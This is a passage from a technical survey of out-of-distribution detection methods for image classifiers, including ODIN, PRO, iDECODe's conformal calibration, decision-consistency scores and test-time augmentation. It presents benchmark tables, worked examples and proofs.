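| Maximum logit | 83.02 | 91.86 | 75.92 | 80.23 | 82.76 |
| ODIN | 82.11 | 89.40 | 70.19 | 70.72 | 78.11 |
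| PRO | 81.00 | 89.80 | 81.94 | 82.63 | 83.84 |

ODIN beat MSP on the two convolutional networks but lost to it by about 10 points on the transformers. Its wins are poor evidence that the pixel step helps, because the maximum logit did better than ODIN on all four networks with a single forward pass. In the PRO paper's figures for ResNet-50, ODIN's advantage over MSP came entirely from far outliers.

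The transformer results have at least two possible causes. The maximum logit also did worse than MSP there, so scores that depend on the size of the top logit's lead may work poorly on these networks. The step probably lowered performance further, since ODIN scored below the maximum logit by 5.7 points on ViT-B/16 and 9.5 on Swin-T. Gursoy and Mansard appear to have used OpenOOD's standard ODIN code, whose smallest step may be too large for these networks.

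PRO improved on MSP on every network, by 0.37 to 2.67 points. This is better evidence than the original ImageNet results because it comes from different researchers and includes three more architectures. But PRO needed several extra forward and backward passes for an average gain of only 1.6 points, and GEN scored higher on all four networks with one pass.

The contrast was larger on images that an attack had altered to fool the classifier. PRO's AUROC averaged 63.5%, compared with 59.9% for MSP and 55.4% for ODIN. On ResNet-50, ODIN fell to 47.8%, worse than chance. Raising confidence in an attacked image's predicted class may strengthen the error that the attack produced.

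### Searching for the most familiar view

A detector can also search over rotations and scalings, which change an image far more than ODIN's step does. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, look for the version of an image that gets the highest familiarity score, then classify that version. They want to recognise rotated, scaled or sheared objects, not detect new classes.

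They compared about 20 scores and nine search algorithms. The best algorithm overall tries random transforms and then refines the most promising ones by following the gradient, using at most 60 evaluations per image. Scores based on distances in feature space worked best. One test used photographs of ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds and rotated. On these images, choosing among 17 rotations by the distance to training images of the predicted class raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. Averaging predictions over 16 rotations gave 54.9%. Choosing the rotation with the best energy score gave only 48.3%, so the energy score was unreliable for choosing the right rotation even for known classes.

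Searching every image lowered accuracy on images that were already upright. Lindner and colleagues therefore search only if the original looks unfamiliar, and keep the result only if its score is better.

Their main experiments use transformed images of known classes, so they do not show what the search does to true outliers. The search will usually make outliers look more familiar to the classifier. For example, the letter E may look unfamiliar to a digit classifier, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it look like a 3. Lindner and colleagues warn that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for the orientation to be correct, and no orientation of an outlier makes its predicted class correct.

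Trying many transforms and keeping the highest score also raises scores by chance. If an outlier's scores over 17 rotations vary independently around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest will average about 0.78.

| Image | Original score | Best score over 17 rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Upright familiar image | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rotated familiar image | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Outlier | 0.60 | 0.78 |

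If familiar images are upright, the search shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.02. If they are rotated, the search improves the gap from −0.05 to 0.02, but the groups are still hard to separate. In practice, scores for neighbouring rotations are correlated, so the outlier's score would rise less than this, but a larger search would give the outlier more chances of a high score.

The gate doesn't solve this problem. With a threshold of 0.70, the upright familiar image skips the search but the outlier doesn't, so the gap is still 0.02. An engineer could use the original image's score to detect outliers and run the search only to classify the images that pass. That keeps the gap of 0.20 for upright images, but it rejects the rotated familiar images that the search is meant to help classify.

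## Training a network to track transforms, with a limit on false alarms

An ordinary classifier is trained to label objects, and its response to a rotated image is a by-product. An engineer can instead train a network to respond to transforms in a known way on familiar images, then treat an unexpected response to a new image as evidence that the image is an outlier. This takes more work than a post-hoc detector because it usually requires training another network.

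### Predicting the transform

In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) trained a network to recognise which of 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations had been applied to an image. Training uses only familiar images and needs no class labels. At inference, the detector applies all 72 transforms to the test image. A simple version of the score averages the probability that the network gives to the correct transform each time.

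Each CIFAR-10 class in turn served as the familiar class, with the other nine as outliers. Average AUROC was 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method tested.

The method needs transforms that visibly change familiar images. One test used the digit 8 as the familiar class, 3 as the outlier and a mirror flip as the only transform. AUROC was 64.6%, because a mirrored 8 still looks like an 8. Swapping the two digits raised AUROC to 95.7%. With 8 as the familiar class again, replacing the flip with a seven-pixel shift gave 91.9%.

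*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and dissimilar features to different images. CSI treats crops, mirror flips and colour changes as copies of the same image, but versions rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as different images. It also trains the network to predict the rotation. Its average AUROC on the same CIFAR-10 test was 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the previous best method.

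Contrastive training reached 87.9% without rotations and 76.5% when rotated versions counted as the same image, so teaching the network to ignore rotation hurt detection. But the best transform depends on the images. On textures, which look much the same at any angle, CSI with rotations did worse than contrastive training without them, while CSI with added noise did better.

Tack and colleagues also found that faulty resizing had left artefacts in the ImageNet and LSUN outliers that Liang and colleagues released for ODIN. On corrected versions, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.6% to 93.3% for ImageNet and from 97.5% to 90.3% for LSUN. ODIN's results on the resized datasets may therefore also be too high.

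### Equivariance and invariance

Suppose a network outputs a label for a photograph of a cat and an arrow pointing from the cat's feet to its head. If someone rotates the photograph by 90 degrees, the label should stay "cat" and the arrow should turn by 90 degrees. The label is invariant, meaning the transform does not change it, while the arrow is equivariant, meaning it changes in a way that follows from the transform.

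Formally, a function f is equivariant if each input transform g has a matching output transform g′ such that, for every image x,

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the output unchanged. The consistency scores of a frozen classifier test for invariance, so they can miss textures such as a brick wall. A network trained to predict the rotation should do badly on the wall, provided the familiar images have a clear upright position.

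Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, detect outliers using equivariance that a network learns from familiar images. They expect this equivariance to fail on images unlike those. Some architectures guarantee equivariance for every input, but that guarantee would be useless for detecting outliers because it would hold for them too.

Other research only partly supports this expectation. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found that training on transformed images usually makes a network more equivariant but does not guarantee it. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that invariance learned this way "mildly generalizes" to outliers, which would make outliers harder to detect. Familiar images can also produce errors, since *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that transforms considerably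 changed the logits of networks trained this way, even though accuracy stayed high.

### The iDECODe procedure

iDECODe turns the network's errors into a decision in five steps:

1. Train a network on most of the familiar images and hold out the rest as calibration images.
2. For each calibration image, draw n transforms at random and measure the network's error on each.
3. Add up the n errors. The image's score is minus this total, so a larger score means a more familiar image.
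4. Score the test image in the same way, with its own random transforms.
5. Compute the p-value below and flag the image as an outlier if it is less than a chosen limit ε.

p = (1 + number of calibration images scoring no higher than the test image) / (1 + number of calibration images)

In the main experiments, the network receives an image and a transformed copy and predicts the transform's parameters. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and true parameters. With an ordinary classifier trained on transformed images, the error can be the squared difference between its outputs for the two images. Kaur and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ, but it worked poorly. They point out that the classifier can give an outlier nearly equal probabilities for all classes in both images, which makes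 the divergence small.

As an example, a detector might use 99 calibration images, five transforms per image and a false-alarm limit of 5%. If the errors on a test image are 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, its score is −2.0. If two calibration images score −2.0 or lower, the p-value is 3/100 = 0.03, so the detector flags the image. If 30 do, the p-value is 0.31 and the image passes. With fewer than 20 calibration images, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, so the detector would accept every image.

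### Why the limit holds

Each image and its transforms count as one package. If the test image is familiar, the 100 packages in the example are independent draws from the same distribution, and the same formula turns each into a score. The scores are therefore exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any outcome, so the test image's score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest.

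Without ties, the p-value is the test image's rank from the bottom divided by 100. It is below 0.05 only for ranks 1 to 4, so the probability of a false alarm is 4%. With k calibration images,

P(p ≤ ε) = ⌊ε(k + 1)⌋ / (k + 1) ≤ ε

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they do not break the limit.

The network must not train on the calibration images. If it did, its errors on them would probably be unusually small, so new familiar images would rank too low and cause extra false alarms.

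Each image also needs its own independent draw of transforms. Suppose half of all transforms are easy and half are hard, and every hard transform causes a larger error than any easy one. An engineer draws one transform for all 99 calibration images and another for the test image. In a quarter of cases, the calibration images get an easy transform and the test image gets a hard one, which guarantees a false alarm. In another quarter, the reverse happens and there are no false alarms. In the remaining half, both transforms are equally difficult and the false-alarm rate is 4%. The overall rate is therefore 27%, above the 5% limit. With independent draws, about half of the calibration images get hard transforms, and the rate is 4%.

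The proof in the iDECODe paper contains a small error. It holds the drawn transforms fixed and then concludes that all the scores have the same distribution, which is false if some images received harder transforms than others. Keeping the transforms random, as in the argument above, corrects the proof. A fixed list of transforms would also work if the engineer applied the whole list to every image.

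### Results

Kaur and colleagues trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and held out 5,000 for calibration. Their transforms rescale an image, rotate it by a multiple of 90 degrees and shift its corners. The table compares AUROC for MSP and for iDECODe with different numbers of transforms.

| Outliers | MSP | 1 transform | 5 transforms | 20 transforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 87.86 | 92.86 | 95.70 | 96.50 |
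| LSUN | 89.90 | 79.47 | 85.98 | 87.94 |
| ImageNet | 87.32 | 82.21 | 87.97 | 89.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.13 | 72.60 | 78.04 | 79.92 |
| Places365 | 83.48 | 96.87 | 99.98 | 99.97 |

Even with 20 transforms, iDECODe did worse than MSP on LSUN and on CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble the familiar ones. The MSP baseline was also fairly weak, because its classifier reused the features of the transform-predicting network. In Tack and colleagues' experiments, MSP from an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 85.8% on CIFAR-100.

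The variance formula for averaged scores fits these gains well. If the scores are normal and both groups have the same spread and correlation, the CIFAR-100 gains from one transform to five and from one to 20 both imply a correlation of about 0.5 between errors on different transforms. At that correlation, averaging over an unlimited number of transforms would reach only about 80.5%, still below MSP.

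The result on Places365 is suspiciously good, because LSUN also contains scenes and iDECODe detected them much less reliably. When Kaur and colleagues used SVHN as the familiar set, AUROC was again almost 100% on Places365 and about 86% on the other four outlier datasets. A difference in file processing could explain the gap, but they did not investigate it.

Changing the transforms also changes which outliers are easy to detect. When the transforms were limited to rotations near 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, AUROC for five transforms rose from 78.04% to 83.08% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 99.98% to 88.15% on Places365. The method provides no way to choose a set of transforms without outlier data.

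With a single CIFAR-10 class as the familiar set, iDECODe averaged 91.2% and CSI averaged 90.0% on the same type of network, but CSI's own paper reports 94.3% with ResNet-18. On a similar test with 20 groups of CIFAR-100 classes, where both methods used ResNet-18, CSI scored 89.6% and iDECODe scored 80.7%.

*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. The tests used one model trained on photographs of faces. When faces were the familiar images and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, AUROC rounded to 100.0%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it was only 55.4%. The second test is harder partly because the model had not trained on CIFAR-10, so it could not have learned the equivariance of those images.

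### What the limit leaves out

The proof does not bound how many outliers the detector misses. A random score would obey the same false-alarm limit but catch only about 5% of outliers. With a threshold that flagged 10% of familiar images, iDECODe with 20 transforms caught every Places365 image but only 51% of CIFAR-100 images.

The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) explain that the false-alarm rate for a given set follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and k + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is the number of ranks that trigger an alarm. They split SVHN's extra images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 each, and the measured rates closely matched this distribution.

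| Calibration images | Average false-alarm rate at a 5% limit | Standard deviation between calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4.0% | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.2 points |

With 99 calibration images, about 26% of engineers would get a detector whose true false-alarm rate is above 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proposes a stricter p-value that keeps the rate within the limit for the calibration set actually in use, with a probability that the engineer chooses. The stricter p-value also makes the detector miss more outliers.

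When outliers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are outliers, and the detector catches half of them while flagging 5% of familiar images. It then flags 50 outliers and 495 familiar images, so 91% of its alarms are false. If the images arrive in a batch, an engineer can limit the expected share of false alarms to α with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position i where the p-value is at most iα/m, and flags every image up to that position. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) explains that p-values from a shared calibration set are dependent, but in a way that does not invalidate this procedure.

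The limit on false alarms may not hold if familiar images change after calibration. For example, a new camera might lower their scores by one standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that used to flag 5% of familiar images would then flag about 26%. The p-values alone are not enough to tell whether the new alarms come from outliers or from the camera.

### Calibrating other scores

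The proof does not use equivariance, so the same calibration works for CoVer's averaged confidence, a consistency score or plain MSP. The engineer scores held-out familiar images using the same views as the test images, then computes p-values from the ranks of the scores. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) likewise notes that conformal p-values can use any score function.

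In the example with 99 calibration images, flagging p-values below 0.05 means flagging scores below the fourth-lowest calibration score. This cutoff is close to the usual threshold that passes 95% of held-out familiar images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) sets its threshold from calibration scores this way. The conformal argument adds a proof that accounts for the size of the calibration set.

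Calibration moves the threshold but hardly changes how the images are ranked, so it can't make a weak score better at separating outliers from familiar images. In Kaur and colleagues' tests with one transform and CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, calibration changed AUROC by at most 0.01 points on every outlier dataset.

Calibration and test images must go through the same procedure. MixDiff's main experiments would violate this requirement because they blend each image with others from its test batch. Blending with a fixed set of familiar images would avoid the problem. An engineer should also choose the transforms, temperatures and weights before calibrating, using images outside the calibration set. TriScore, for example, is tuned on familiar images, so this proof would apply only if calibration used a separate set.

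The way a detector combines transforms can also affect its false-alarm rate. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) computes a separate p-value for each transform of a video clip or other time series, then combines them with Fisher's method. For two p-values with product t, the combined value is t(1 − log t). This formula assumes that the p-values are independent, but p-values from the same clip may be correlated even if the transforms are drawn independently. If two p-values were always equal, a 5% limit would allow a false-alarm rate of about 9.3%. iDECODe avoids this problem by adding up the errors before ranking the images.

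### Augmentation in conformal prediction

Conformal methods can also produce prediction sets, lists of classes that include the correct one with a chosen probability. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, tested whether averaging over transforms makes these lists shorter. They used a fifth of their held-out labelled images to learn a weight for each transform and the rest for calibration. Using the same images for both could have broken exchangeability.

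The table shows the average number of classes in a set for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The baseline is RAPS, a standard method that discourages large sets. The other columns add 12 transforms with equal or learned weights.

| Chosen probability | RAPS | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37.8 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| 95% | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Across the experiments, learned augmentation made the prediction sets 10% smaller on average without making them less likely to contain the correct class. On corrupted images, the sets were 14% smaller and again no less likely to contain the correct class than those from ordinary conformal prediction, although neither method has a coverage guarantee for such images.

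Shanmugam and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better ranking of the correct class. Augmentation often moves that class up even when it is far down the list, for example from 200th to 100th place. Outliers have no correct class, so detecting them does not benefit in this way, but it still requires separating tuning from calibration.

iDECODe gives more direct evidence for outliers. With a threshold that flagged 10% of familiar images, going from one transform to five raised the share of SVHN outliers caught from 84.1% to 93.8%. On CIFAR-100, the share rose only from 43.8% to 48.7%.

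## When stability under transforms repeats what softmax confidence already says

Every view in a consistency score requires another pass through the network, which is wasted if the original output already contains the same information. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested this in 201 evaluations, mostly on detecting wrong predictions. On clean images, checking whether a prediction stayed the same under mild transforms added almost nothing to MSP or the logit margin. The check helped when noise or an attack had made the classifier overconfident.

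### Wrong predictions and unknown classes

Error detection ranks a classifier's correct predictions above its wrong ones, while outlier detection ranks familiar images above outliers. The two tasks conflict on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, such as a dog classified as a cat. These images should score low in error detection but high in outlier detection.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use two scores with separate thresholds and accept a prediction only if it passes both. They measure performance with F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of familiar images that are both accepted and correctly labelled. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, MSP alone reached an F1 of 67.42% with near outliers and 57.03% with far ones. Adding the best second score raised these to 67.67% and 59.16%, so it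 helped mainly with far outliers.

These gains are optimistic because Li and colleagues picked the thresholds on the test images. In a fairer test, they picked thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the outliers, then used handwritten digits as the outliers for evaluation. Adding ReAct to MSP still raised F1 from 24.4% to 26.0%.

MSP has long been hard to beat at error detection. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that no widely used method outperformed a softmax baseline across a range of realistic failures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also describes softmax confidence as a strong baseline. Kalita and Singh's results four years later are mostly consistent with these findings.

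### The Decision Consistency Framework

Kalita and Singh's Decision Consistency Framework (DCF) applies six mild transforms: a two-degree rotation, 10% increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. It then computes three quantities for each image:

- Label stability = the share of the six views that keep the original predicted class
- Confidence deviation = the average absolute difference between a view's MSP and the original's
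- DCF score = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − confidence deviation)

Suppose the original MSP is 0.80. Five of six augmented views keep the predicted class, with MSPs of 0.78, 0.82, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.70, and the sixth switches to another class with an MSP of 0.55. Label stability is 5/6, or 0.833. The absolute differences from the original MSP average 0.073, so the DCF score is 0.880.

Confidence deviation ignores which class the model predicts. If an augmented view changes the prediction from "cat" at 0.80 to "dog" at 0.80, label stability falls, but the view adds nothing to confidence deviation.

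A high DCF score can also come from a classifier that is unsure about everything. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one network for 50 steps. The network was right 79.3% of the time, but its average confidence was only 25.5%. Mild transforms barely changed this low confidence, so its average DCF score was 0.945, close to the fully trained version's 0.955.

### How far the logits must move

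Let z be the original image's logits, z′ a transformed copy's logits, and Δ = z′ − z the change. The size of the change, ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each logit. The flip inequality states that a transform can change the predicted class only if

logit margin of the original ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

To prove it, suppose the predicted class changes from a to b.

1. Class b's new logit is at least as high as class a's, so z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a.
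2. Rearranging gives Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ z_a − z_b. The right-hand side is at least the original margin, because the margin is a's lead over its closest rival.
3. The left-hand side is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|. For any numbers u and v, (|u| + |v|)² ≤ 2(u² + v²), so this sum is at most √2 × √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²).
4. Including the other classes' squared changes can only make the square root larger, so the margin is at most √2 ‖Δ‖.

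For example, a three-class classifier with logits 4, 2 and 1 has a margin of 2.

| Change in the logits | √2 ‖Δ‖ | New logits | Does the class change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, +0.5, 0 | 1.0 | 3.5, 2.5, 1 | No |
| −1.1, +1.1, 0 | 2.2 | 2.9, 3.1, 1 | Yes |
| −2, −2, −2 | 4.9 | 2, 0, −1 | No |

The first change is too small to flip the class. The last is large enough, but it lowers every logit equally, so the class stays the same. A large logit change is therefore necessary for a flip but not sufficient.

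The inequality holds for any image and any classifier that picks the highest logit. The original output already contains the margin, so any new information from stability must come from how the transform changes the logits.

### The redundancy condition

Suppose a classifier produces identical logits for 100 untransformed images and labels 80 of them correctly. The table shows two ways a transform might affect these images.

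| Correct predictions that flip | Wrong predictions that flip | Share correct among flipped images | Share correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| 5% | 40% | 4 of 12 (33%) | 76 of 88 (86%) |

In the first row, a prediction's chance of being correct stays at 80% if it flips. In the second row, that chance falls to 33%, because the transform flips wrong predictions more often than correct ones.

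Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition generalises the first row. If, among images with the same original logits, the logit changes do not depend on whether the prediction is correct, then

P(correct | logits, label stability, confidence deviation) = P(correct | logits)

In that case, adding label stability and confidence deviation can't raise AUROC above that of the best score computed from the original logits. But MSP may not be that best score, so a consistency score could still beat MSP by capturing information in the logits that MSP ignores.

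### Error detection on clean images

The table gives AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones. The frozen networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and only their last layer was trained for the new task. They included convolutional networks and transformers, and were tested on CIFAR-10, two other sets of natural photographs and a set of retinal scans.

| Networks | Runs | MSP | DCF score | Label stability |
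|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.0 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 89.1 | 85.5 | 70.7 |
| Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 78.1 |
| Thirteen frozen networks on CIFAR-10 | 39 | 86.5 | 77.8 | 70.4 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 85.4 | 78.6 | 67.8 |

The DCF score did worse than MSP in every group. On the frozen convolutional networks the difference was 5.7 points, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 7.3, and computing the DCF score took 8 to 15 times as long. Measuring the change in all the probabilities, instead of only the highest, raised the DCF score's AUROC on these networks from 81.9% to just 82.8%.

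Label stability also did badly at catching confident mistakes, where it would be most useful. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, it had an AUROC of 50.8%, compared with 77.3% for the margin. Each run had only about 15 such mistakes, so results for single runs are noisy.

Kalita and Singh tested the redundancy condition more directly by taking the images from the 84 runs on frozen convolutional networks and transformers and sorting them into ten groups by margin. Within these groups, the average AUROC for predicting errors was 51.5% for the size of the logit change and 53.5% for label stability. Transforms moved the logits of correctly and wrongly labelled images by similar amounts, so the margin largely determined which predictions flipped.

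This test holds only the margin fixed, but the condition requires holding all the original logits fixed. The test also leaves out the networks trained from scratch. The condition may fail for those networks, because averaging confidence over several views beat MSP on them. Either the extra views contained new information about correctness, or MSP made poor use of the original logits.

Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging across views gives a better estimate of the probability implied by the original output. But if the views were redundant, this better estimate would not let averaging beat the best score from the original logits.

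On the thirteen frozen networks, averaging confidence across the views detected errors only as well as MSP did. Agreement between the views' labels was a much worse detector, reaching just 74.2%.

### Noisy and attacked images

The redundancy condition is likely to fail when the original logits are distorted. Kalita and Singh examined this with CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 types of corruption. The images still show familiar classes, so the task remains error detection.

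Across all corruptions, the DCF score had an AUROC of 82.8% and MSP had 83.5%. On the four noise types, however, the DCF score beat the logit margin by 5 to 11 points. Average confidence on noisy images was 38 percentage points higher than accuracy. A score using only the blurred view reached 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the margin.

Blurring removes some of the noise in an image, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise. Feature squeezing detects adversarial attacks in the same way. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplified the image and summed the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after.

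Kalita and Singh trained a model to predict errors from confidence and stability together, then measured how much including stability helped on noisy images. That benefit did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of corruption.

| Images used to train the combined model | Gain from stability on noisy images, in AUROC points |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 13 |
| All other corruptions, including other noise | 6.7 |
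| Clean images | 0.9 |
| All corruptions except noise | 0.2 |

Without noisy images to learn from, the model did not learn to rely on stability under noise. An engineer who already knows that a camera produces noisy images could still use the score from the blurred view directly, since it needs no labelled examples. Stronger transforms are not a general solution, because raising all six from the lowest strength to the highest reduced the DCF score's AUROC on clean images from 90.3% to 75.5%.

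Adversarial attacks reversed the ranking of MSP and the DCF score. Kalita and Singh changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range to make the classifier mislabel images. The DCF score separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 83%, against 37% for MSP. MSP did worse than chance because the attack made the classifier very confident in the wrong class.

An attacker who knows about DCF can try to make the wrong prediction stable as well. With a limit of 8/255 and a strong emphasis on stability, detection AUROC fell to 5%, but only 9% of the attacks changed the label. With a weaker emphasis, 86% changed the label and the AUROC was 67%. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of this attack. Gursoy and Mansard's attacker fooled both the classifier and TriScore on most images, so a better attack on DCF may be possible.

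### The no-flip certificate

The flip inequality can also identify predictions that are unlikely to flip, without transforming the test image. An engineer first passes n familiar calibration images and their six transformed copies through the network. For each image, let R be √2 times the size of its largest logit change. The rest of the procedure takes three steps:

1. Choose a limit β, such as 5%.
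2. Sort the R values and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, q is the 951st smallest.
3. Certify a test image if its original logit margin is greater than q.

If q is 6, an image with a margin of 7 gets a certificate and one with a margin of 5 does not. If a transform did flip a certified image, the flip inequality would require that image's R to be at least its margin, and therefore greater than q. By the same ranking argument as in conformal calibration, this happens to a new familiar image with a probability of at most β. Therefore:

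P(the image has a certificate and at least one transform flips it) ≤ β

The calibration images need no labels, and each test image needs only one pass. In the 84 frozen-network runs with a 5% limit, the rule certified 23.2% of images on average. Certified images that flipped made up at most 0.3% of the images in any run. The classifier correctly labeled 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the others.

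On CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of images for the convolutional networks, so the 5% limit would have held even if every certified image had flipped. The limit therefore does not guarantee that at most 5% of certified images flip.

Outliers can have large margins too, so a certificate is not evidence that an image is familiar. The probability limit also does not cover outliers, because they come from a different distribution than the calibration images.

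### Do outliers move more at the same margin?

Kalita and Singh also tested outlier detection on a small scale, using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset and 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares the AUROC values from this test with the results for attacked images. Feature movement is the distance an image's feature vector moves under the six transforms.

| Score | Attacked images, 2/255 | SVHN outliers | CIFAR-100 outliers |
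|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0 | 89.0 | 85.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Label stability | 76.1 | 68.4 | 72.5 |
| DCF score, all six transforms | 82.9 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| DCF score, noise only | 58.3 | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Feature movement | 91.4 | 76.8 | 81.1 |

Feature movement detected attacks better than any other score in the table but did much worse than MSP on both outlier datasets, so success against attacks is poor evidence that a score can detect new classes. The full DCF score also lost to MSP on outliers. A score using only the noise transform beat MSP on SVHN in 39 of 42 runs, which Kalita and Singh had not predicted, but it did worse than MSP on CIFAR-100.

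The redundancy condition can be restated for outliers by replacing "correct" with "familiar", though Kalita and Singh do not do this. If familiar images and outliers with the same original logits have the same distribution of logit changes, then the transformed views cannot improve on the best outlier score computed from those logits. This would apply to averaging as well as to consistency scores. The evidence about errors can't show whether the condition holds for outliers, because it compares familiar images only with other familiar images.

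Stability under transforms could add information where logit-based scores do poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that these scores had an AUROC of only about 60% at separating ImageNet photographs with several valid labels from ImageNet-OOD outliers, and were close to chance on the "striped" category of Textures. But stability may fail on the same images, because a crop could make the classifier switch between two correct labels for a familiar photograph but barely change a texture.

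Existing comparisons do not match outliers and familiar images on the model's original output. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that a small gradient step shifts MSP more for outliers than for familiar images. But outliers often start with smaller margins, and softmax saturates at large margins, so MSP could shift more for outliers even if the logits of both groups moved equally. The comparison behind confidence mutation, the effect reported for CoVer, comes closer because it matches images on their scores, but it does not match them on all their logits.

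*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that uses instability under noise to detect outliers. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median score, and measures instability as the median distance of the scores from that median. Stable images get a bonus only if their median score is above the lowest 5% for familiar images, because some far outliers have low but stable scores.

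The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks with GEN as the underlying score. FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged as out-of-distribution. The figures for plain GEN come from the PRO paper, which used the same benchmark and type of network.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Instability alone | 70.45 | 60.64 |
| Median score | 83.73 | 53.79 |
| ROSS | 84.72 | 45.77 |
| Plain GEN, no added noise | 90.30 | 41.04 |

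Stability improved the median score, but ROSS still did worse than GEN on the original image, so the comparison shows that stability adds information to a score weakened by noise, not to the original output. Stoica and colleagues accept somewhat worse detection on ordinary images in exchange for resistance to attacks. When an attack could change pixels by up to 8/255 to raise the scores of outliers, AUROC was 54.3% for ROSS and 3.5% for plain GEN.

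A direct test would adapt Kalita and Singh's fixed-margin comparison:

1. Sort familiar images and outliers into narrow groups by their original logit margin.
2. Apply the same transforms to every image and record the size of each logit change.
3. Within each group, calculate the AUROC for separating familiar images from outliers by the size of the change, with smaller changes counting as more familiar.
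4. Average the results over the groups, separately for each transform and outlier dataset.

An average near 50% would mean the size of the logit change adds little information beyond the margin. A clearly higher figure would mean the logits of outliers change more than those of familiar images with the same margin. Images with equal margins can still differ in their other logits, so a stricter version would also match them on predicted class and energy score. Kalita and Singh logged the original and transformed logits from every run, so they may be able to make this comparison for SVHN and CIFAR-100 without rerunning the networks.

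## When transforms damage predictions on familiar images

Transforms can help detect outliers only if a classifier's predictions on familiar images stay roughly the same after the transform. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (April 2026), Daniel Medeiros tested how transforms affect accuracy on three sets of medical images. Averaging predictions over transformed copies nearly always made the classifier less accurate.

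### Accuracy on three medical datasets

The datasets belong to MedMNIST, a collection of medical images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. PathMNIST has nine classes of colorectal tissue, DermaMNIST seven classes of skin lesions, and BloodMNIST eight classes of blood cells. Medeiros trained four models on each dataset: logistic regression on the raw pixels, a small fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18.

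The transforms were random flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, mild crops, colour changes and blur. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original images, then the change in percentage points after averaging the class probabilities of 50 transformed views. The average excludes the original image.

| Model | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | BloodMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3, −5.3 | 67.3, −0.5 | 74.7, −7.7 |
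| Fully connected network | 50.4, −0.6 | 68.4, −0.1 | 79.5, −8.8 |
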